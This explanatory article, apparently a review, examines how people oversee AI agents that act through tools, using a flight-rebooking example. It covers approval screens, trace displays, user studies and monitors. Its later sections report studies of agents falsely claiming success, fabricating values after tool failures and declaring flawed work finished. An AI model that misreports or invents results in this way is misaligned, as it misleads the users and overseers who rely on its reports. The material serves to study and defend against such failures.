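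Below this, she could approve the change, see other flights or refuse. The agent writes none of the lines, so if it misunderstood her, the preview would show a new flight that contradicts her request. If it had picked the wrong Wednesday, for example, the meeting line would show the mistake. For a trip with connections, the preview should also show the time between flights and whether she has to collect her bags. Those details would have revealed that the ticket in the Goodwin lawyers' example was useless.

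The "Not changed" line may be the most valuable, because the hotel doesn't appear in the call or its arguments. She wouldn't have seen it on the airline's website either.

A preview can include only what the software behind it finds. Hossain and colleagues tested the program that assembles the evidence for their screen, and it detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction. At the others, a reviewer would have seen a tidy summary that left out the fact she needed. She could discover such a gap only by noticing a missing or odd record, so the links to the underlying records are useful even if she seldom opens them.

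### When nobody answers

Asking for approval requires someone to be there to answer. If a change in the employee's calendar starts the agent at night, nobody sees the prompt.

When an agent has no one to ask for approval, the simplest solution is to stop. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code normally responds to a blocked action by looking for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. In headless mode there is no user to ask, so it ends the process instead.

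Stopping is safe only if the work can be left as it is overnight. If the agent has held a seat but not yet changed the ticket, the hold expires and the employee still has her old flight. If it had cancelled the old ticket first, she would have no flight. An agent that may have to stop should therefore ask for approval before it gives up anything the user already has.

A second option is to queue the request. MCP's new way of asking questions suits this well, because the original call has ended and no connection has to stay open while she sleeps. The server can put everything it needs to continue into a string that the client returns with her answer. Model Context Protocol recommends that the string expire soon and work only for the same user and request, so that her approval of one flight can't authorize the purchase of another. A client could still use the same approval twice before it expires,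 so a server that must charge her only once has to enforce that itself.

A queued request can also be out of date by the time someone approves it. If the agent finds a fare at midnight that costs $90 more and the employee approves it at seven in the morning, the software has to compare the current price and flight with the ones she saw before it buys the ticket. If either has changed, for example because the ticket now costs $240 more, it has to ask her again.

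The third option is to send the request to her phone. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that otherwise run in a text terminal. When the agent reaches an important step, it submits a proposal and waits. The user opens a web page that shows the proposal in a suitable form, such as an email with editable paragraphs or a plan as a series of cards. She can edit or approve it, and the agent continues with her version. In one demonstration, an agent on a remote server drafted an email. The user opened the draft in her phone's browser, edited a paragraph and confirmed it, and the server sent the email.

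Zhuang and colleagues present three demonstrations of remote approval and no controlled user study, so they show that it works technically but not that people make good decisions on a small screen between other tasks. AgentClick also relies on the agent to follow written instructions about when to submit a proposal, and models don't always follow instructions. An employer that needs a guarantee that calls will wait for approval should hold them in its own gateway and use a page like AgentClick's only to display them.

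For the Madrid trip, the three options work best together. The agent holds the seat, the gateway queues the change, and the employee gets the preview on her phone. If she hasn't answered when the hold expires, the agent stops and her old ticket remains valid. But that ticket is for Tuesday, so if she is unreachable until Wednesday, she will miss both the flight and the meeting. The employer can avoid this by naming a colleague to receive the request if the employee hasn't answered an hour before the hold expires.

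## What should the agent show its user, and what can people make of it?

Suppose the employee approved the new flight on her phone, and a few hours later she wants to know what the agent did. The software can show her a trace, the record of an agent's steps that a person gets to see. A screen agent's trace can include screenshots, but this agent made six API calls without using a screen, so someone has to decide how to present those calls to her.

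A full trace buries an error among irrelevant details, and a summary may leave the error out. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, advises designers to fit the depth of explanation to the task and the user, because too much detail slows people down and too little erodes their trust. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell designers which details to drop.

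### The six calls in three displays

Here is a shortened log of the rebooking:

```
1 get_booking     {"ref":"XK4T9P"}
  {"out":"LIS-MAD 2026-10-13 07:10","cabin":"Y","bags":1,
   "ret":"MAD-LIS 2026-10-15 18:40","price":210}
2 get_policy      {"staff":"40718"}
  {"cabin":"Y","max_extra":200,"intl":"approval"}
3 search_fares    {"from":"LIS","to":"MAD","date":"2026-10-14"}
  {"results":41, ...}
4 hold_fare       {"flight":"LIS-MAD 2026-10-14 06:35"}
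  {"hold":"hld_7c21","cabin":"Y","bags":0,"expires":"18:00"}
5 change_booking  {"ref":"XK4T9P","hold":"hld_7c21"}
  {"status":"confirmed","charge":90}
6 send_email      {"to":"40718","template":"itinerary"}
  {"status":"sent"}
```

Her old ticket included a checked bag and the new one doesn't. She couldn't have noticed this in the preview she approved, because it had no line for baggage. To find the change here, she has to compare `"bags":1` in the first result with `"bags":0` in the fourth. In the full log, the details of 41 flights would lie between them.

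A step summary is much easier to read:

> Found your booking. Checked the travel policy. Compared 41 flights. Held a seat for Wednesday morning. Changed your booking for $90 more. Emailed you the itinerary.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but what she got doesn't include the bag. The summary leaves this out because it covers only what the agent did.

The third display compares her trip before and after the change:

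| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flight to Madrid | Tuesday, leaves 7:10 | Wednesday, leaves 6:35 |
| Cabin | Economy | Economy |
| Checked bag | Included | Not included |
| Return flight | Thursday, 18:40 | Thursday, 18:40 |
| Hotel | From Tuesday night | From Tuesday night |
| Ticket price | $210 | $300 |

Below it, she could read which requirements the result meets and what the agent assumed:

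| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| Met: she lands before the meeting | Arrival at 8:55, meeting at 10:00 |
| Met: same cabin | Economy on both tickets |
| Met: a person approved the international trip | Her own approval |
| Assumed: she would rather fly on the morning of the meeting | She didn't say |
| Assumed: her hotel booking should stay as it is | She didn't say |

Now she can see at a glance that the bag is missing. The hotel row shows, as the preview did, that she still has a room for Tuesday night. But she can see the baggage change only because a designer included a row for baggage. Without it, this display would leave out the change, as the summary does.

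### What users of Magentic-UI overlooked

The list of requirements and assumptions comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web. Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

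In the first study, people ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. They asked the agent to put a pizza in a shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the passes in ten of twelve.

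In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have checked the cart, but the employee has no cart to check, so a wrong line in a log would probably mislead her more easily.

The errors in the aquarium task were harder to see. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

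Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and some opened the details only when something in it looked odd. Several had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One trusted the agent even after noticing that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website. Professionals seem to work similarly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot-checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

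### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. There were 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study. All 12 saw a finished task, judged whether the agent's answer was right, and could always open the full trace.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those completed. It also listed the assumptions that had affected the result.

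| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence by itself. The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each display was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have had the easier errors.

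The reasons people wrote for accepting a wrong answer are more informative. Half of the participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process was sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the rebooking would invite the same mistake, because it would show the same six steps in the same sensible order even if the agent bought a ticket for the wrong Wednesday.

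Besides taking more time, the specification left some participants feeling lost because it didn't explain how the agent had reached its answer. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. But one participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

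### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer.

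Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread), with a correction for small samples. When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. The 41-second difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of roughly 62 seconds, and after the correction *g* is −0.65, where the minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

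| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the better display, instead of 35. The time saving is promising, but its interval includes zero, and over all answers the saving was only 12 seconds. The rise in confidence is the largest effect in the table and the only one whose interval excludes zero, though barely. People who overlooked an error were more confident with the better display.

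The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. One participant objected that a tick can't show degrees of confidence and looks "100% confident". For the rebooking, the ticks should therefore come from the airline's records, as the lines of the preview do.

The test may also have understated how much the display can improve accuracy. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the whole task themselves, which would have reduced any difference in accuracy between the two conditions. Several said they would never make that effort in everyday life.

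### Evidence that users can handle

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) try to make checking more active. They first examined 96 recorded runs of browser agents. On average, an agent took 12 steps and visited five pages, but only a quarter of the steps were relevant to its answer. The rest were dead ends, repeated attempts and scrolling.

HANSEL uses a language model to pick the pages the answer depends on. It reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters restored and the relevant passages highlighted in red. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. The user sees the wrong place name in the search box, corrects it there, and gets a new list that is still filtered for students and sorted by price.

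Fourteen people tested HANSEL on eight tasks, four of which had a wrong answer from the agent. They alternated between HANSEL and a baseline that showed the answer with links to the pages the agent had visited. Both versions included the log of steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to notice the error and correct it.

Participants took an average of 130 seconds to submit a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the baseline. They were correct in 46 of 56 trials (82.1%) with HANSEL and 42 of 56 (75.0%) with the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent had been wrong, they were correct in 68% of trials with HANSEL and 61% with the baseline. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 4.82 with the baseline to 6.05 with HANSEL.

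HANSEL's time saving is the better supported of the two because it was about as large across all trials as across the correct ones, but its baseline was easier to beat. A link usually opens a page in its default state, so HANSEL's participants had to set the agent's filters again by hand. The other study's baseline, Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, already had screenshots of what the agent saw. Both studies found faster checking, higher confidence, and a small gain in accuracy that may not be real. Neither study was large enough to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

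A company could reasonably adopt such a display to save its employees time. It shouldn't treat the display as a reason to give the agent riskier work, because there is no good evidence that people let fewer errors through when they use it.

Some of HANSEL's users mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without asking whether those steps were right. They also depended on HANSEL's selection of pages. In a separate test, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and a user has no obvious way to tell when a page is missing.

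### From web pages to API calls

Both studies concern agents that work in a browser, where there are pages to reopen or screenshot. An API result is a few lines of data, so applying the findings to an agent like the employee's is an inference. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested how well people review the finished work of an agent that called a service's API.

The closest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), involved people earlier in the process. It gave 248 people an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step with simulated tools. In some conditions, people could correct the plan, the execution or both. Their involvement helped when the plan was flawed or a step went wrong, but it didn't help them trust correct outcomes and distrust wrong ones. He and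 colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled them, much as reasonable processes misled Magentic-UI's users. Being involved also took considerable mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, whereas the displays for checking afterwards raised it. The agent was far weaker than current ones, so its success rates are more out of date than the findings about trust.

Another experiment used no screenshots, although it concerned code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

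Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. But in 23 cases they only repeated a supplied example, asked the agent to check its own work, or did something equally general. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of those they didn't recognise it. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund could, because the total should then be zero.

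When the employee rereads the confirmation email, she is doing the equivalent of running the supplied example again. She will find the missing bag only if something prompts her to check the baggage allowance. The best argument for a before-and-after table is that it shows her the comparison without requiring her to guess what might have gone wrong. But Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such a display, and the share of defects fixed in their study ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

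### Who writes the list of assumptions

In the Magentic-UI studies, researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand. A product needs software to write them, and the agent is poorly suited to this because it may not detect its own assumptions.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second language model, called a monitor, can find the decisions that a user should check. One of their tests uses 100 real programming sessions. In a typical session, the user objected to a decision the agent had made, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor reads the session up to the objection and has to name the decision and point to the evidence.

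The researchers also built a program that organises the log first. It groups each of the user's demands with the agent's actions and response, and keeps links to the original entries. The program improved the score for naming the decision for seven of the eight models tested, but the best score was still only 0.52 out of 1.

An automatic list of assumptions would therefore have serious gaps at present. Programming sessions are long and messy, so a monitor might do better on six calls to an airline. But the user can't see which assumptions are missing, and a short list looks reassuring. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study, however, suspected that the overview was incomplete when it showed few or no assumptions.

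### Reports while the agent is still working

Rebooking one flight takes the agent about a minute, apart from the wait for approval, but moving a team of 12 to new flights could take an afternoon. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. But one of them said that if he didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". When the agent changed its plan, participants also wanted to see how the new version differed from the old one.

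Model Context Protocol supports basic progress reports. In the November 2025 version, the client can ask for updates on a call, and the server may then send a number that increases with each update, optionally with a total and a short message. These updates cover only that call and measure how much work is finished, so a call to book twelve tickets could show "7 of 12" even if all seven tickets booked so far were for the wrong day.

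A report on the whole task has to come from the application that runs the agent. For the team's trip, it might read: "The agent has changed seven of 12 tickets and spent $610 of $1,500. Since your last visit, it has moved two people to a route through Barcelona because the direct flight is full. At 15:00, it will move on to five tickets that can't be refunded." The $1,500 is the spending cap, which Nielsen wants users to agree to at the start. The organiser can see from the 15:00 time how long she has to object.

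Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people tolerated non-urgent interruptions poorly. The agent could therefore leave the report on a page for the organiser to check, and send notifications only for the change of route and the coming deadline.

A string of good reports may also make her less careful. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed, so this is only a hint that a single success makes people less careful again.

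### Screens made for one result

Designers cannot prepare a table for everything an agent might do, so some applications can instead display an interface made for a specific result. Formats for doing this differ in who makes the interface.

With MCP Apps, the service makes the page, so the airline would design the card that shows the employee her new flight. With A2UI, a format that Google released in December 2025, the agent describes the interface as data, for example a card with two columns and a button. The application then builds the interface from its own catalogue of approved components. This prevents the agent from inserting its own code into the page, but the agent can still leave out a row of information.

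The airline, the agent and the employer could each leave out something the employee needs to know. The airline would rather not draw attention to the baggage fee. The agent omits what it treats as unimportant, so if it overlooked the bag when choosing the flight, it will probably do so again when making the card. Her employer's template would include the price and the approval, but might not mention that she has to get up at four.

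In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and found that many already display the agent's plans and actions, because users like it. They still want regulators to protect such features, since developers may drop them for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test (a trial that gives different users different versions). Laws already prescribe parts of interfaces, such as the unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng and colleagues would start with features that developers have little reason to offer voluntarily. A list of what the agent didn't check seems to qualify, because it makes the product look worse.

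Without waiting for a regulator, an employer can set a minimum list of rows for each kind of action and have ordinary software fill them in. For a changed ticket, these would include times, price, baggage, refund conditions and the bookings that depend on the flight. The agent could add rows but not remove any, and the software would mark any value it couldn't find as "not checked". The employee would then have seen the missing bag whichever company designed the card.

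### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't prescribe a trace, a summary or any other specific display.

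The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An agent that only rebooks flights is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that screens job applications through a company's personnel software would.

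Such a provider will have to decide what makes an interface "appropriate". Asking users whether they feel in control would be a poor test, since confidence rose in both browser studies without a clear gain in accuracy. The provider could instead plant errors in the agent's work and count how many the users find.

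## Can the agent's own report of what it did be believed?

The last of the agent's six calls emails the employee to tell her that her flight has changed. Nothing compares that email with the airline's records before it goes out, so it can be as wrong as the Magentic-UI log that listed three items in a cart holding two. The agent might send any of these emails about her trip:

| What the airline's system holds or returns | What the agent writes | Kind of report |
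|---|---|---|
| A ticket for Wednesday | "You're booked on Wednesday's 6:35 flight." | True |
| Still the ticket for Tuesday | "You're booked on Wednesday's 6:35 flight." | False success |
| Still the ticket for Tuesday | "The airline rejected the change, so you still have Tuesday's ticket." | Honest report of a failure |
| A ticket for Wednesday, but an unreadable baggage allowance | "Your ticket includes one checked bag." | Fabrication after a tool failure |

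False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the system state shows that it is not. The agent may have done nothing or done the wrong thing, such as moving her to the wrong Wednesday. In fabrication after a tool failure, the agent states a value even though the tool that should have supplied it returned nothing usable. This can happen in a task that otherwise succeeds, as in the last row. With the honest report, she still has no Wednesday flight, but she knows it and can call the airline.

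Researchers identify these errors by comparing an agent's report with what happened. This comparison can't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone, but its intent makes little difference to an employee who arrives at the airport with a ticket for the wrong day.

### How many claims of success are false

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The runs come from the public results of τ²-bench, whose airline and retail policies Yu and colleagues turned into rules. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave.

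Advani searched the agent's last message in each of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". A person who read 200 of these runs agreed with the resulting label in 91.5% of them. Another 361 messages matched both kinds of phrase or neither and count as ambiguous. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Area | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failed runs | False successes as a share of all runs |
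|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

The 45% for the airline is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of the agents' reports were false. The employee has only a message that her run succeeded, and she needs to know how often such messages are wrong. If every successful airline run ended with a claim of completion, 1,404 claims would be true and about 177 would be false, or one in nine. The share would be higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

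GPT-5.2 presented 13% of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so for 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. The developers have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state for itself. Advani does not claim that this causes agents to make fewer false claims, because telecom is the only one of the three areas with such a customer, its tasks differ from the airline and shop tasks, and it produced just 15 false successes. A proper test would give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

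Advani also analysed older runs from AppWorld, a test in which agents use personal apps for email, payments and music. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, so the figures are of historical interest. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they recorded a status. They wrote that status into a database field, so this result at least doesn't depend on how anyone interprets their wording.

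### Why model judges miss false success

A company could have another language model read each run and decide whether the agent finished the job. Advani tried this on 295 of the customer-service runs with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best result from any judge with any prompt was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's last message. Telling Sonnet 4.5 exactly which actions the task required didn't improve on that.

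The judges took confident wording as evidence that a task was complete. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of what had actually happened. A company that chose between agents on such scores could end up preferring the less honest one.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge still reached only about 0.6 when Advani removed everything the agent had said and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. The judges evidently also had trouble telling from the calls whether the outcome was right. All five judges are older models, and current ones may do better.

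Advani got better results from a far simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise words and word pairs typical of false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company had people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program's selection would contain 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it selected were fine, so it is only useful for choosing which runs a person reads first. It also needs training on each business's vocabulary, since its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

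### Errors that no tool announces

An agent can also write a false report because a tool returned incorrect information. Researchers test how agents handle this with fault injection, which means deliberately breaking one part of a system and observing how the rest responds.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Three kinds of fault produced an error message, because the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected the name of an argument. With the fourth kind, the call appeared to work but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20–60% off or a list with an entry missing. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families ran 1,920 trials, and Kraishan analysed the 1,694 in which the planned fault occurred or no fault was planned.

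Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms. If false alarms were equally common in both situations, the agents noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. Another language model classified the agents' reactions, and its labels matched a human reader's for 86% of a sample.

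The wrong values usually had little effect on the system state. Agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of these trials, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs of the same task agreed. Kraishan explains that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error affects its report but not the environment. The employee's ticket could therefore be correct while the email about it gives the wrong baggage fee.

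In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made sure the tool could never supply the answer. In one example, a user asks for a bank account balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value `#Zx!!`. An honest agent says the account service returned something unreadable. A fabricating agent might reply that the balance is $4,182.30, or pass on `#Zx!!` as the balance. It could also claim it has no access to account balances, which is a false excuse because the tool exists to look them up.

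The researchers call both fabrications and false excuses dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to base its answer on the tool's result, was dishonest in 14.1% of 688 cases. It was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest in 45.3% of cases where the tool reported "ok" and returned `[REDACTED]` in place of the value.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on real files and databases with nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed nearly as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19% of runs, so an agent's success rate is a poor guide to how it reports its failures.

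In this study, "fabrication" means any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added those rows up correctly but reported the result, 32,000, as total revenue, when the true figure was 48,750. The 6–26% is therefore the rate at which a user would receive a wrong figure, and models made figures up less often than that.

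The agent fabricated most often when it received incomplete data, in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, the agent fabricated in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported that it had failed in 78.1%. To confirm that the returned content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues injected faults at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. The agent fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

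It is unclear whether more reasoning protects against such errors. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that models designed for extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. These results could both hold, because the first comparison removes a step from one agent and the second compares different models.

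### Giving the agent a way to report failure

A model instructed to answer from a tool's result may have no instructions for what to do when there is no result. Sethi and colleagues examined nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

An added instruction required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before the answer and listed what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result, without a named failure state, lowered them only to 6.54%. Giving the model something it is allowed to write when it has no answer evidently helps.

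Ordinary software can read the status line, so a company could stop any answer marked FAILED before it reaches the user. It should also stop answers without a status line, because nearly half of those in the tests contained a fabrication.

The result comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and the simulated tools always failed, so the test couldn't measure how often the instruction makes a model report a failure when the tool has worked. The model could also recognise most of the bad results by checking them, since `#Zx!!` plainly isn't a bank balance, but it would have no reason to write FAILED if a tool returned a wrong but plausible balance.

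Other tests of instructions suggest the same limit. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to make up a value. Fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but after incomplete data it stayed at about 40%. An agent can follow an instruction to report missing data only if it has noticed that something is missing.

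An agent can give a false report even after an obvious failure if the user pushes for an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. People scored 3,600 responses. The table shows the share that falsely claimed success, with separate rows for the three larger models.

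| Model | No special instruction | Told to be open about failures | Required to fill in status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

When the larger models had no special instructions, nearly all their false claims came in response to requests that forced them to choose an answer or pressed them to conceal the failure. Forced-choice requests led to false claims of success in 85% of responses. With neutral requests the rate was close to zero, which fits the honest reports of announced errors that Sethi and colleagues observed. An employee who asks "Did the change go through, yes or no?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks what happened.

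The strictest instruction required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, and the instruction worked on both small and large models, which makes this better evidence than a test of one model. But most of the tasks had a single step. Every task was blocked, so Zhu and colleagues also couldn't measure false reports of failure. They changed the wording and the fields together, so they can't tell which produced the improvement.

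### Measuring before claiming

In the log of the employee's rebooking, the agent sends the email right after the airline responds "confirmed", without reading the booking again. A company could require the agent to reread the booking before saying the task is done.

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested such a rule in computer-aided design. Agents wrote code for mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes, and geometry software built each part and measured it exactly. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent declared finished even though it missed at least one requirement. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted 13 tasks three times in each arrangement.

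Agents that had a single attempt and no measurements declared the part finished in 153 of 156 cases, and 22 of the 156 (14.1%) were silent failures. In the second arrangement, agents could revise their code, received the measurements of each version, and couldn't declare a part finished until they had seen the final version's measurements. Silent failures fell to 5 (3.2%), and the share of the agents' claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%.

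The second group had both the measurements and the rule about when agents could claim a part was finished. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a third group that received the same measurements but could declare a part finished without seeing those of its final version. These agents had 14 silent failures, against 5 in the second group, and only 68% of their claims were true. The difference in silent failures narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference in true claims is far too large to be due to chance. Access to measurements evidently isn't enough if agents can claim a part is finished without seeing the measurements of its final version.

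The rule doesn't make the agent draw the right conclusion. One part needed a hole 30 mm deep, and the geometry software reported a depth of 15 mm. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted in its final message that the hole was half the required depth, but still declared the part done.

For the rebooking, the software around the agent could make a seventh call to read the changed booking, and hold the email until the agent has received the result. That record would show `"bags":0`, but the agent would still have to compare it with the old ticket and mention the difference. Software checks a postcondition against the system state, so the check doesn't rely on the agent to notice or report the difference.

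The study is small, it included no OpenAI or Google models, and 19 of the 31 silent failures in its main comparison came from two tasks. A mechanical engineer interpreted the description of one of these, an L-shaped bracket, differently from how the grading program scored it. Without that task, silent failures still fell from 16 of 144 to 2. Design software can also measure nearly everything that matters about a metal part, whereas a booking record can't show whether the employee has time to get from the airport to her meeting. The benefit for agents that call ordinary business services is therefore plausible but untested.

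### A second model with something to check

The judges that did so badly had to assess a run as a whole. Kaynar and colleagues gave a second model, the Monitor, a narrower job. An early version decided on its own whether the agent had fabricated its final answer. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

In the final version, ordinary code does most of the checking. It looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' results and recalculates sums and averages. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judges only whether the answer addresses the question. The model also follows the run after an error appears and can tell the agent to try something else. An objection doesn't block the answer, which the agent may revise once.

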